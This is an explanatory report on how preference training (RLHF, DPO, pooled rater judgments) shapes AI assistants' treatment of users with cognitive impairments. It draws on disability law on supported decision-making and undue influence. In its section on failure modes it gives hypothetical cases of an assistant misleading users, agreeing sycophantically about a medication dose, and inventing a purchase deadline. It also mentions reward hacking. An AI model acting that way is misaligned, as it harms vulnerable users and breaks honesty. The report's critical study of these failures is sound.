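# Do preference-trained AI assistants serve or exploit users with cognitive impairments?

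## Who the users are and how preference training works

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. Developers then adjust the model to produce more of the kinds of answers that people, or other models standing in for people, rated higher. This adjustment, called preference training, strongly influences an assistant's tone, how long its answers are and how readily it agrees with users.

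Many people who use AI assistants, or could use them, have a cognitive impairment, meaning a lasting or progressive limit on memory, attention, reasoning, language or planning. They can gain a lot from an assistant that will explain the same letter five times without irritation. Some will also find it harder than most users to notice when the assistant is wrong or is flattering them.

### The people

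The American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities (AAIDD) sets three criteria for intellectual disability in its *Defining Criteria for Intellectual Disability*: significant limits in intellectual functioning (an IQ score of about 70 to 75 or below), significant limits in everyday adaptive skills, and onset before the age of 22. The adaptive skills include reading, handling money and telling time, but also gullibility, wariness and the ability to avoid being victimized, so clinicians consider whether a person trusts too easily when making the diagnosis. AAIDD also tells assessors to assume that limits often coexist with strengths, and that people function better with the right support over time.

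About 1% of the population has an intellectual disability, according to the American Psychiatric Association, and about 85% of those people have a mild form. People with a mild form are probably the most likely of this group to use a chatbot alone. In England, where the usual term is learning disability, 343,520 people aged 14 and over were on the official register in October 2025, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *Learning Disability* page. The register includes only people whom doctors have recorded.

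Dementia usually begins late in life and gets worse. According to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Dementia* (2026), 57 million people were living with it in 2021, and there are nearly 10 million new cases a year. The 2026 *Alzheimer's Disease Facts and Figures*, from the US charity the Alzheimer's Association, describes how early symptoms differ by cause. People with Alzheimer's disease often begin by forgetting recent conversations, names and events. Vascular dementia, which follows damage to the brain's blood supply, may start with slowed thinking and trouble making decisions or plans. Frontotemporal dementia typically spares memory in the early stages but markedly changes personality or language. About 60% of people with it are between 45 and 60. The early symptoms of dementia with Lewy bodies, such as visual hallucinations, may change dramatically within a day, so an assistant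 that suits someone in the morning may not suit them by evening.

Mild cognitive impairment (MCI) is a decline that the person or their family notices but that leaves the person largely independent in everyday life. Some people with MCI go on to develop dementia, while others stay stable or return to normal. Estimates of its prevalence vary. The Alzheimer's Association estimates that about 20% of Americans aged 65 and over have MCI, while its page *Mild Cognitive Impairment (MCI)* gives 12% to 18% of people aged 60 and over. *Cognitive Ageing in Africa*, a systematic review, cites two worldwide estimates, 15.56% and 23.7%. Much of the variation comes from differences in method. In the African studies, test cut-offs alone produced nearly three times the prevalence that clinical criteria did.

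Few of these people know they have MCI. The Alzheimer's Association cites an estimate that only 8% of older Americans with the condition receive a diagnosis. About 65 million Americans are 65 or older, so a 20% rate implies about 13 million with MCI, roughly 12 million of them undiagnosed. Dementia goes unrecognized too. Even among Medicare patients with a dementia diagnosis in their billing records, only about half report being told about it. A safeguard that relies on users to disclose an impairment will miss most of this group.

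Acquired brain injury is brain damage that occurs after birth, from a blow to the head, a stroke, an infection or a lack of oxygen. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Traumatic Brain Injury Research Priorities* (2026) lists effects on thinking, memory, emotion and personality. Most injuries are mild, though for many people the effects become chronic. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Examining Traumatic Brain Injury as a Chronic Condition* (2026), the researcher Andrea Schneider cited a survey in which 15.7% of US adults aged 40 and over reported a past head injury with loss of consciousness. Many of those people have no lasting impairment. Angelle Sander, who works with a 35-year database of moderate and severe injuries, told the same workshop that change in functioning is more common than stability. Thinking can keep improving into the fifth year, and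 decline is common between the fifth and the tenth. Effects can also vary over shorter periods. *Manifesto 2024* (2024), from the British brain injury charity Headway, describes hidden effects that often fluctuate.

Aphasia is a language impairment caused by brain damage, most often from a stroke. It can affect any combination of speaking, understanding, reading and writing, and may leave reasoning largely intact. A person with aphasia may know exactly what they want to ask but be unable to type it. Someone with early Alzheimer's disease may have nearly the opposite difficulty, writing a fluent question but forgetting the answer ten minutes later.

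Autism and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) are distinct from intellectual disability, though the American Psychiatric Association lists both among the conditions that often occur alongside it. ADHD affects attention and planning to widely varying degrees. Many autistic people have no intellectual disability or language impairment, so a finding about autistic users in general is weak evidence about users with the limits described here. Some authors define cognitive disability more broadly; for example, *Transforming Perceptions* (2025), a review of generative AI and cognitive disability, includes autism, ADHD and dyslexia.

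The broadest official figure comes from CDC's *Disability Impacts All of Us Infographic*, which reports that 13.9% of US adults have a cognitive disability. County Health Rankings' *% Disability* page rounds the figure to 14% and dates it to 2022. It is based on one survey question, in which CDC asks whether the person has serious difficulty concentrating, remembering or making decisions because of a "physical, mental, or emotional condition". Someone with severe depression could truthfully answer yes, so the figure is best read as the share of adults who report such difficulty at a given time, whatever the cause.

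### How preference training works

Preference training starts with a model that developers have already taught to follow instructions by training it on examples of good answers. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Suppose a user asks for help with a letter about a rent increase. The model produces two answers. Answer A has five friendly, well-organized paragraphs. Answer B has four short sentences giving the new rent, the date it starts and who to call. A rater, a person paid to compare answers, reads both and picks A. The developer stores the request, the chosen answer and the rejected one, and repeats this for many requests.

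Nobody can ask a rater about every answer the model might ever give, so the developer next fits a reward model, a second model that takes a request and an answer and returns a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, in which r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

If the scores are equal, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. It rises to about 73% if A scores one point higher and about 88% if A scores two points higher. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both answers doesn't change it.

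Fitting adjusts the reward model so that its predictions match the raters' choices. For each stored pair, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. When the model scores A one point higher than B, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Fitting looks for the scores that make the total penalty across all pairs as small as possible.

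In the last stage the developer adjusts the assistant itself. It generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A second term holds the assistant near its starting point. For each answer the procedure maximizes, on average:

reward - β × log(new probability of the answer / original probability)

Here β is a positive number that the developer chooses. A large β keeps the assistant close to the original model, and a small one lets it chase the score. (Direct preference optimization, the main subject of the survey, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model.)

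A smaller β makes the tuned assistant favor the higher-reward answer more strongly. Liu and colleagues show that the best possible assistant under this trade-off multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward / β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the original model was equally likely to give either of the two rent answers, and A's reward is one point higher. With β at 1, the tuned assistant picks A over B 73% of the time, the same split as among the raters. It picks A 88% of the time with β at 0.5, and more than 99.99% of the time with β at 0.1. Real training stops short of this ideal solution but moves in the same direction. A moderate majority among raters can therefore become a near-uniform habit in the assistant, and answer B, the four short sentences that a quarter of raters preferred, may almost disappear.

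The reward model scores an answer using only the request and the answer itself. Unless the request mentions it, the score doesn't account for who is asking or whether that person understood the reply. A high score is a prediction of approval. Liu and colleagues list reward hacking, in which the assistant learns to raise the score without giving better answers, among the method's known problems.

In 2025 and 2026, laboratories combine this procedure with several others and publish little about how much they rely on each. Some write principles for the assistant's conduct and train on them. Often a model compares two answers against the written principles or a scoring guide, which is much cheaper than paying a person to do it. For mathematics and programming, software can check the result by comparing it with a known answer or running the code. Companies also collect feedback from users, such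 as a thumbs-up.

Each of these methods slightly changes how training accounts for users with impairments. Written principles can mention such users explicitly, which anonymous comparisons cannot. A model acting as judge can still only estimate whether a person with memory loss would follow the answer. Automatic checking has made assistants much better at tasks with a right answer, but no comparable check exists for whether a tenant understood a letter. User feedback comes from the public, including people with impairments, but it records only what they liked at that moment, and only from those who pressed the feedback button.

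### Four ways an assistant can fail these users

An assistant misleads a user when its answer leaves them with a false belief, even if every sentence in the answer is true. For example, a man with an intellectual disability shows an assistant a letter saying he may be entitled to a refund. The assistant cheerfully explains how refunds work, and he concludes that the money is coming and spends it.

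Over-deferring means accepting what the user, or a carer typing for the user, has said when there is good reason to check or disagree. For example, a woman with dementia writes at nine o'clock that she has taken her heart tablet. At ten, in the same conversation, she writes that she forgot it and will take it now, and the assistant replies that this sounds sensible. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for the general tendency to agree with or please a person even when that means being less accurate or giving worse advice.

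Manipulation means steering a person's belief or choice by exploiting a weakness rather than by giving reasons they can assess. For example, a man's brain injury makes it hard for him to pause before buying. When he tells a shopping assistant that he wants to think about a purchase, it invents a two-minute deadline.

An assistant serves someone worse when it gives them less accurate, less complete or less usable help than it would give another person with the same need. For example, a man with aphasia might type "rent letter, no pay, help" and receive a paragraph on budgeting, while his neighbour, who asks about the same rent increase in full sentences, receives the steps for challenging it. Withholding information because someone has mentioned a diagnosis also counts, as does talking down to people.

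The categories overlap (the reply about the tablet also misleads), and none requires that anyone at the company intended harm. They call for different measurements. A researcher has to learn what a person believed after reading an answer to find out whether it misled them, and needs a comparison with other users to show worse service.

### Kinds of evidence

Only studies of real users with cognitive impairments can directly show what these people understand, believe and choose after talking to an assistant. Such studies are few and mostly small, and recruiting through clinics and services leaves out people who are undiagnosed. What a study can show also depends on who took part and what the researchers measured. *Transforming Perceptions* summarizes work by Gadiraju and colleagues, who ran 19 focus groups in which 56 people with various disabilities tried out a chatbot. The chatbot's answers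 focused on wheelchairs and tended to portray disabled people as passive, sad and lonely. This is good evidence of stereotyping, but it has little bearing on whether a user with dementia would follow the chatbot's advice.

Simulated users are cheaper to study than real ones. A researcher instructs a language model to play someone with a poor memory, or adds a line about a disability to an otherwise identical request, and repeats the test thousands of times. Because everything else stays fixed, such experiments can show convincingly that an assistant changes its behaviour when the description changes, but not that a real person would be harmed. The simulated user has only the difficulties its designer specified, and a fluent model imitating aphasia may be a poor substitute for someone who has it.

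Proxy groups are people who share some feature with users who have cognitive impairments, such as little formal education, limited English or old age. Some of these features are linked to impairment. WHO names low educational attainment as a risk factor for dementia, and the Alzheimer's Association reports research suggesting that schooling delays the symptoms even when the brain changes are present. But most people who left school early have no cognitive impairment. If an assistant gives them worse answers, that is a good reason to test it with people who do have an impairment, but the gap for those people could be larger or smaller.

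The public learns about incidents through court filings, news reports and company statements. One well-documented case proves that a kind of harm can happen, and a transcript may show how the harm developed turn by turn. But a case doesn't show how common the harm is, because nobody knows how many similar conversations ended well. A legal complaint also presents only one side's account until a court has tested it.

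## What separates support from undue influence

Showing that an assistant manipulated a user, or gave way to one too easily, requires a standard of good help. Disability law has one for human helpers. Lawmakers in many countries have been moving away from substituted decision-making, in which a guardian or someone similar decides for a person with a disability. They are replacing some of it with supported decision-making, in which people decide for themselves with help from supporters they choose. Supporters close enough to help with a decision can also steer it. Lawyers call steering that goes too far undue influence, and they disagree about where it begins.

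### Article 12 and the fight over substituted decisions

The shift owes much to Article 12 of the 2006 UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. Under the article, people with disabilities have the same legal capacity as everyone else, so they can own property, sign contracts and take out loans. States must give them access to support in using that capacity and keep the support free of conflicts of interest and undue influence.

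*General comment No. 1* (2014), by the UN committee that monitors the treaty, distinguishes legal capacity from mental capacity. Legal capacity means holding rights and being able to act on them, while mental capacity means a person's decision-making skills, which vary between people and with the circumstances. The Committee found that most states conflated the two and took away people's legal capacity because of a diagnosis, because they had made a choice with bad consequences, or because they had failed a test of understanding and weighing information. It rejects all three grounds. It objects that officials apply the test in a discriminatory way to disabled people, and that the test presumes that one person can assess the inner workings of another's mind.

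If a person's wishes are still unclear after real effort to learn them, the Committee wants decisions to follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of the person's best interests. For a man with advanced dementia who no longer speaks, that would presumably mean working out from how he has lived what he would want, even if a doctor would choose differently. Skowron (2019) points out in *Giving substance to 'the best interpretation of will and preferences'* that the Committee has said little about how to do this.

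The larger dispute is over whether substituted decision-making must end altogether. The Committee says it must, and that adding support alongside guardianship isn't enough. Its general comment originally defined substitute regimes by three features: they remove legal capacity, they let someone else appoint the decision-maker, and they rest on objective best interests. A 2018 correction changed "and" to "or", so any one feature now suffices. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *CRPD corrections and updates*, a post on a British legal website, notes that the definition now covers far more laws, though the Committee probably meant this from the start.

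Several governments don't accept this. Ireland ratified the treaty in 2018 with a reservation that keeps substitute arrangements where they are necessary and have safeguards. Canada has a declaration and a reservation on the same article, and in its *Concluding observations* on Canada (2025) the Committee again asked the government to withdraw both. The Committee criticized Germany in 2023 because a guardianship reform had left some substitute decisions in place, according to a compilation by the International Disability Alliance.

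An assistant has no legal power to decide for anyone, so both sides would have it start by helping the person decide. They disagree about what it should do when the person typing is a guardian with authority over the impaired person's money.

### Three legal systems

England and Wales kept substituted decisions, but only as a last resort. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, everyone is presumed to have capacity. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help have failed, or merely because the person's decision is unwise. The official notes to the Act say these steps could include finding a place where the person is comfortable or bringing in an expert to help them express their views. Someone else decides, in the person's best interests, only if an impairment of the mind or brain still leaves the person unable to understand, retain, use or weigh the information,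 or to communicate a decision. The UN Committee rejects this kind of test.

The Legal Aid Board's *Applications under the Assisted Decision Making Act 2015* describes three tiers of support under Ireland's Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015, which has been in full operation since April 2023. At the first tier, a person signs an agreement with a decision-making assistant, who helps them decide. At the second, they sign one with a co-decision-maker, who decides jointly with them. The highest tier is a decision-making representative, usually appointed by a court. People can also name an attorney in advance to act for them if they lose capacity.

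So far the Irish have made little use of the lighter tiers. The state's Decision Support Service has registered over 7,000 arrangements, according to the Government of Ireland's *Minister of State Higgins welcomes Independent Report*. More than 5,000 are powers of attorney and more than 2,000 are orders appointing representatives. Hayes Solicitors' *Assisted Decision Making (Capacity) Act 2015* reports 202 assistance agreements and 185 co-decision agreements, and suggests that few people know about them. Moving people out of the old system has also been slow. The Act gave the courts until 26 April 2026 to review every adult ward of court. Shortly before the deadline, the law firm Arthur Cox (2026) reported that the courts would not finish a significant number of these reviews in time.

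In the United States, support with decisions is usually formalized in a signed agreement. Texas passed the first statute on these agreements in 2015, and by late 2024 eighteen states and the District of Columbia had one. The person names a supporter and lists the kinds of decisions they want help with, such as money, housing or medical care. A doctor or bank that relies on the agreement in good faith is typically protected from liability. Adults with disabilities could already ask a friend for advice, so the agreements create few new rights. Their main effect is to make third parties more willing to accept the person's decision. Accountability is often weak, as only a few states hold supporters to the duty of loyalty and care that a trustee owes, and North Dakota bars the person from suing a supporter for negligence.

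### What supporters do, and what researchers have measured

Much of a supporter's work is finding information, setting out the options, talking through what each would mean and helping the person tell a doctor or landlord what they have decided. *Perspectives on the essential skills of healthcare decision making*, which deals with young people with intellectual disabilities, adds that the supporter first learns where the person needs help and how best to communicate, and agrees with them on how they will work together. The UN Committee also counts measures that don't come from an individual supporter, such as a bank explaining its accounts in an understandable format. It wants support to build people's skills and confidence so that they can manage with less help later if they wish.

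The research is mostly about how support feels to the people giving and receiving it. *Experiences and perceptions of everyday decision-making* (Casey, Trayer and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 81 papers on adults with intellectual disabilities and their supporters, of which 69 were qualitative and only seven were quantitative. *Decision making by people with intellectual disabilities*, a review of 33 articles, found that trusted relationships, open dialogue, accessible information and knowing the person well helped with decisions. People also reported numerous restrictions on what they could decide. Interviews are good evidence of what people value in a supporter, but they can't show how often support prevents a bad loan or a bad tenancy.

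Dementia researchers have run more experiments, with modest results. According to *Project DECIDE, part II*, a German trial protocol, earlier ways of presenting information to people with Alzheimer's dementia improved their understanding but not their overall capacity to consent, which also requires reasoning about the choice. The DECIDE team therefore planned to assess 80 people both at home and in a clinic, in random order, to see whether familiar surroundings help.

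Shared and surrogate decisions about dementia care are related to supported decisions but not the same. *Enhancing shared and surrogate decision making for people living with dementia* (Geddis-Regan, Errington and colleagues, 2020) found only eight studies of them that met its criteria. Six years later, *A mixed methods feasibility evaluation of a shared decision-making intervention* (Aworinde, Ellis-Smith and colleagues, 2026) was still testing whether one shared decision-making program was practical to run.

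So the case for supported decision-making rests more on rights than on measured outcomes. The evidence comes from people with cognitive impairments, but their supporters were human, so the benefits may not carry over to software. The Alzheimer's result is still a useful warning when evaluating an assistant, because a user may understand an answer and still be unable to use it to make a decision.

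### Six models of undue influence

The legal scholar Craigie (2021), in *Conceptualising 'Undue Influence' in Decision-Making Support for People with Mental Disabilities*, compares six ways of drawing the line.

Under the UN Committee's modes-of-influence model, influence is undue if the interaction between a supporter and the person they support shows signs of fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation. This gives supporters clear guidance, but it misses cases where a kind, honest supporter's opinions overwhelm the other person's.

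The overborne-will model comes from English property and contract law. A judge asks whether pressure overpowered the person's volition "without convincing the judgment". Appeals to affection or gratitude are legitimate, and a person "may be led but not driven". The person's state matters a great deal, since merely talking to someone weak and ill can tire them into agreeing for the sake of quiet. Influence can be undue even if the influencer means no harm. In one case, a pregnant woman refused a blood transfusion just after spending time alone with her mother, a committed Jehovah's Witness. The appeal judges found undue influence, though the mother presumably acted in good faith. Craigie worries that this model would let a supporter press very hard, so long as the person ends up convinced.

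On the inference model, a court can presume undue influence without proof of what anyone said. The relationship must involve trust or dependence, and the transaction must be one that ordinary motives such as friendship don't readily explain. The other side must then rebut the presumption, typically by showing that the person had independent legal advice. Support relationships meet the first condition almost by definition. In practice, the transactions that need explaining tend to be those that leave the person worse off, so a court would scrutinize risky choices but overlook a supporter who bullied someone into a prudent one.

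The incapacity model treats a person whose will is overborne by someone else as lacking mental capacity. One court concluded that a woman with a learning disability lacked capacity because her husband's coercive pressure left her unable to weigh the pros and cons of contraception. Craigie objects that this treats a problem between two people as a defect in one of them.

The will-and-vulnerability model comes from cases in which the High Court protects vulnerable adults who may well have capacity. In one case, the elderly Mr Meyers had the capacity to decide whether to live with his son, but the judge found that the son's "insidious and pervasive" influence had taken that decision away from his father, although there was no evidence of force. Craigie doubts that the vulnerability element adds anything, since judges applying the overborne-will model already consider the person's condition.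 She also worries that courts will treat disability itself as a sign of suggestibility. AAIDD does list gullibility among the adaptive skills that clinicians assess, but this is a reason to assess each person rather than presume that anyone with a disability is suggestible.

Craigie's own discursive-control model builds on the work of the philosopher Philip Pettit. On this model, influence is undue when it limits the person's ability to respond to the features the options already had, or limits the conversation the person and supporter can have about them. A supporter may point out likely consequences and ask how they fit with what the person cares about. Adding a threat, a reward or emotional leverage is undue, and an uninvited "if I were you" might be too. If courts used this model, they might set aside too many decisions.

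Craigie thinks the overborne-will, inference and discursive-control models could each suit support relationships, though each has drawbacks. The overborne-will and discursive-control models seem most useful for judging an assistant because neither requires proof of bad intent, which is hard to establish for a person and harder for a language model.

### Whether a supporter may challenge a choice

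Disability organizations disagree about how much a good supporter should challenge the person they support. Scope, in the Australian state of Victoria, tells support workers to stay neutral and to find someone else if they can't avoid influencing the person. The Scottish group People First says good support challenges people but never takes away their right to decide.

A case study from Scotland's Mental Welfare Commission falls between support and undue influence. A young woman with a mild learning disability plans several large tattoos that will leave her struggling with her bills, after new friends tell her she can stay in the group only if she gets them. The Commission proposes making sure she knows the options and their drawbacks, and has time and a suitable place to think. It doesn't propose helping her deal with the friends.

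Neutrality appeals because well-meaning people have taken so many decisions away from disabled people. Craigie replies that hardly anyone would accept neutrality from a friend. If someone asked a friend for help deciding on a personal loan, and the friend only supplied the facts and noted the person's wishes, most people would think the friend had helped badly. She adds that, for people with impaired memory, declining to help with the impairment may itself be disabling.

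People First's position seems more workable for an assistant. An assistant can't really be strictly neutral, since it has to put some option first and leave some details out. A user who has forgotten about the rent also needs someone to mention it. But at some point the assistant has to stop challenging the user. Disability advocates use the phrase "dignity of risk" for a person's entitlement to make choices that carry reasonable risks. The UN Committee also insists that protection from undue influence must respect the right "to take risks and make mistakes".

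### A loan of 500 dollars

Suppose a woman with a mild intellectual disability asks an assistant whether to lend $500 to a friend she met three weeks ago. She has $800, and her $450 rent is due in nine days. The friend has promised to repay her next month and told her that real friends help each other. The friend and the assistant could each be influencing her unduly.

On the overborne-will model, it matters whether the friend persuaded her or wore her down. The appeal to friendship is ordinary persuasion if she believes the promise and likes the idea of helping, but not if the friend has called six times this evening and she would agree to anything to stop the phone ringing. Asking why she wants to lend the money can help an assistant tell which happened.

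The same standard applies to the assistant's reply. Suppose it sends 600 words of warnings and repeats them whenever she objects. If she gives up because she is tired, and not because she has noticed the rent problem, the assistant has overridden her will rather than persuaded her, even if it was right about the money.

The inference model is more useful against the friend. Friendship explains a loan of 20 dollars more easily than it explains handing over more than 60% of her savings after three weeks. If the friend also had her trust or some hold over her, a court could presume undue influence and require the friend to rebut it. An assistant could apply the same idea by slowing down and suggesting that she talk to someone with nothing to gain from the loan. But the inference model would reveal few of the assistant's own failings. If the assistant frightened her out of lending, she would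 still have her 800 dollars, which would need no explanation. The case for inferring undue influence would be much stronger if the assistant had steered her towards a lender that pays the assistant's developer.

Under the discursive-control model, the assistant may raise anything that already bears on the choice, including the rent, the chance that the friend won't repay her and her wish to be generous. If the friend threatened to end the friendship unless she agreed, that would be undue influence, and so would the assistant saying it would be disappointed in her. Flattery is a less obvious problem, because praising her as a generous friend rewards her for saying yes and makes her less likely to keep discussing the risks.

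She asked whether she should lend the money, so Craigie's doubt about uninvited advice doesn't apply. It is probably safer to give an opinion after she has talked through the options, because someone inclined to agree may stop thinking as soon as they hear it.

A decent reply would first ask what she has to pay for this month, since she mentioned neither rent nor savings. It could then tell her that the loan would leave her with 300 dollars, 150 short of the rent, and that she could also lend less, wait or say no. Next it could ask what would happen if the friend didn't pay her back. If she answers that she could lose the money and be late with the rent, but wants to lend it anyway, the assistant should help her do it as safely as possible, for instance by writing down the amount and the repayment date.

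### Tests for an assistant

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, has begun to work out how supported decision-making would work online. Its *Cognitive Accessibility Research Modules* (2026) include an early draft on the subject, dated 5 February. W3C doesn't endorse the draft, and some of the features it suggests are untested and may not work, so it provides design ideas rather than evidence.

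The draft's main idea is that the user decides how much a helper can do. One person may want a helper who only advises. Another may let the helper view an account and receive alerts about risky activity, and a third may want the helper to approve or cancel some decisions. The task force behind the draft doesn't assume that helpers are honest, so it suggests checking regularly that the user still wants the arrangement and isn't being coerced, and asking the user to confirm when a transaction goes through or the system blocks one. Users can also keep some purchases private from the helper, as someone might who welcomes help with groceries but prefers to buy cigarettes alone.

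For people who can't hold many items in memory, the draft's example shows two hotels side by side, so the reader can compare them without having to remember either. One costs $440 and charges $200 for canceling, while the other costs $400 and lets guests cancel free until the day they arrive.

Together with the legal material, this suggests six questions to ask about any conversation in which an assistant helped someone decide:

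1. Did the user understand the options? The evidence should be the user's own account of what would follow from each one. W3C's draft likewise calls for a demonstration of understanding and not a yes-or-no answer.
2. Is the choice the user's own? The user should be able to give a reason that isn't just the assistant's last sentence repeated. The answer should also survive a neutral rewording of the question and, if the decision can wait, another day. People do change their minds, so a different answer is a reason to ask again.
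3. Did anyone add pressure? This covers threats, deadlines, guilt and flattery, whether from the assistant, a friend or a carer. It also covers wearing the user down with length or repetition.
4. Does the helper gain from the choice? The helper may be a relative who will receive the money, or a company that earns more if the user buys something or keeps chatting.
5. Could the user take a risk? Once the user has understood the danger and chosen, the assistant should still help with any lawful and reasonable plan.
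6. Could the user do without the help? The user should be able to refuse it, switch it off or reach a person, and shouldn't become less able to decide alone.

An evaluator can judge largely from a transcript whether the assistant pressured the user and whether it was willing to help with a risky choice. The evaluator has to ask the user to learn whether they understood the choice and whether it was their own. What the helper gains may depend on business arrangements that don't appear in any conversation.

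### An assistant is not a supporter

These tests are based on a relationship that an assistant doesn't have with its user. In the UN Committee's account, the person chooses the supporter, and outsiders can verify the supporter's identity and challenge the supporter's actions. Ireland's Decision Support Service supervised 1,047 decision supporters in 2024, according to the Irish government's statement on its 2024 annual report. No comparable body supervises an assistant as a supporter, though AI and consumer laws forbid some exploitation of vulnerable people. An assistant's developer can also change its behavior overnight.

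Support also depends partly on knowing the person well, according to the studies of intellectual disability, and an assistant usually lacks that knowledge. A sister might notice that the 500-dollar loan is the third this year. An assistant that starts each conversation afresh can't, and one that keeps a record can't easily tell whether the woman or her new friend is typing.

An AI assistant may do better than a relative in one respect, because the user can end the conversation without hurting anyone's feelings. That makes it easier to exercise the right to refuse support, at least for people who haven't grown attached to the assistant. Still, the closest match to an assistant in *General comment No. 1* is probably a bank that explains its accounts in an understandable format. The UN Committee counts this as support, even though the bank isn't acting as anyone's personal supporter.

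## How pooled ratings affect users unlike the raters

Developers of AI assistants mostly rely on raters rather than testing answers with people who have intellectual disabilities. The little that companies have published suggests that these raters are young, well educated and good at reading. If people with cognitive impairments want something different from an answer, their preferences can have little effect on the average rating. Whether this has made assistants worse for them is harder to establish.

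### Who the raters are

Most of the public detail about raters dates from 2022 and 2023. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviews the documentation for OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. About 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree, and 75% were under 35. Anthropic's early raters all lived in the United States, and most came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. More than 70% had a degree, and about 80% were 45 or younger.

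The way companies selected raters probably narrowed these pools further. OpenAI screened candidates partly on how well their rankings agreed with its researchers' rankings. Anthropic didn't screen for agreement, because it hoped for diverse views, but it favored the most prolific workers. Meta tested the grammar, reading comprehension and writing style of people who wrote example answers for Llama 2, though it is unclear whether the people who compared answers took the same tests. Someone with aphasia might well fail such tests, and someone with a brain injury might pass them but work too slowly to count as prolific.

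Chalkidis reports raters' gender, age, education, location, ethnicity and sexual orientation but not disability, although the companies may have asked about it. About 1% of people have an intellectual disability, so even a random pool of 40 would include none of them about two times in three, and these pools were far from random. Milder difficulties with memory or concentration are common enough that some raters presumably had them, but those raters had still passed whatever tests the company set.

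Companies disclose almost nothing about the raters for newer models. Chalkidis found no information about OpenAI's raters for GPT-4 or its successors, and none at all for Gemma or Qwen. For recent Claude models, Anthropic says only that it works with data platforms that engage and manage the people who choose between outputs. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how openly they describe acquiring their training data. Google and Meta got 33%, Anthropic 25%, OpenAI 8% and xAI zero. IBM got 100%, but a company can get that score without disclosing anything about disability, because the item on data workers covers only their pay, location and legal protections.

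*OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which presents a test of AI agents that operate computers, reports that when recruiting "non-technical" annotators, the vendor generally sought people with at least a bachelor's degree and strong technology literacy. These annotators were working on a benchmark, not training an assistant, but their recruitment gives some idea of whom vendors look for. If even non-technical annotators need a degree, people with intellectual disabilities are unlikely to be in either the technical or the non-technical pool.

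Academic papers, too, often say little about their annotators. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,667 annotation tasks in language-technology papers from 2018 to 2025. Papers described how they recruited annotators for 90.4% of the tasks, but gave the annotators' language proficiency for only 24.0% and their training for 18.7%. For subjective tasks, the audit recommends reporting background such as age, gender, nationality and political orientation. It doesn't list disability as an example, and it warns against collecting sensitive personal data unnecessarily. *Aya Model* (2024) reports that the developers of a multilingual model didn't formally ask annotators about their education or social background. The developers believed that background had no effect on the data, but nobody can check this without the missing information.

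An unrepresentative pool of raters does no harm if everyone wants the same thing. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected about 23,000 judgments from 550 raters on which of two actions they favored in a described situation. The average inclinations were consistent across nationalities, ages and genders. But those groups aren't defined by memory or reading ability, and people who agree on what to do may still differ in which explanations they can follow. Raters with and without cognitive impairments seem much more likely to differ on how long and difficult a text should be than on which action to take.

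### How pooling works

Suppose raters compare two answers about a rent increase, one dense and one plain. Of the raters, 95% each prefer the dense answer with probability 0.7. The other 5% find dense text hard to use and prefer it with probability only 0.2. (These numbers are invented.) If everyone judges the same number of pairs, the share of comparisons that the dense answer wins is:

0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.675

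If a share P of ratings favor one answer over another, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward difference of ln(P / (1 - P)). Here the dense answer scores 0.73 points higher than the plain one, compared with 0.85 without the minority's ratings. A reward model trained only on the minority's ratings would score the plain answer 1.39 points higher, but because these raters are 5% of the pool, they reduce the dense answer's lead by only 0.12.

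Later training can wipe out even that small effect. A low β ties the assistant only loosely to the original model, which amplifies any majority preference. If β is 0.1 and the original model was equally likely to give either answer, including the minority's ratings only reduces how often the ideal tuned assistant gives the dense answer from 99.98% to 99.93%, even though four in five minority raters would have chosen the plain answer.

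For the plain answer to win, the minority would have to be much larger. Writing m for its share of the pool, the break-even point is:

0.7 × (1 - m) + 0.2 × m = 0.5

This gives m = 0.4, so the minority would have to make up more than 40% of the raters. Collecting more comparisons from the same pool doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of 0.675 more precise.

Real pools are likely to give such a minority less weight than its share of the raters, because a rater's influence on the reward model depends on how many comparisons they supply. If minority raters work half as fast as the others, they supply 2.6% of the comparisons instead of 5%, and the gap widens from 0.73 to 0.79. Screening raters for agreement with the researchers can remove the minority altogether. If the researchers always favor the dense answer, a typical majority rater agrees with them 70% of the time and a minority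 rater 20%, so the company may well reject the minority rater as unreliable.

Pooling ratings also loses information about how much each person has at stake. Most of the majority might find the dense answer slightly more thorough, while someone in the minority can't use it and misses the deadline for challenging the increase. Anthropic's early method dropped the weakest preferences and counted all the others equally. Meta asked Llama 2's raters how strongly they preferred an answer and trained the reward model to score the two answers further apart when the preference was strong. That would help if the raters included people who struggle with dense text.

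A majority vote is a poor way to choose an assistant's answers, since the assistant can write a different one for each person, though it is a defensible way to choose a leaflet that everyone will get.

### When the request reveals who is asking

A reward model scores an answer together with the request, so it can learn that different requests call for different answers. In Anthropic's and Meta's early procedures, the raters wrote their own requests. A rater with aphasia would therefore have written a message like "rent letter, no pay, help" and preferred a short reply, and the reward model could have learned to score short replies higher for messages like that.

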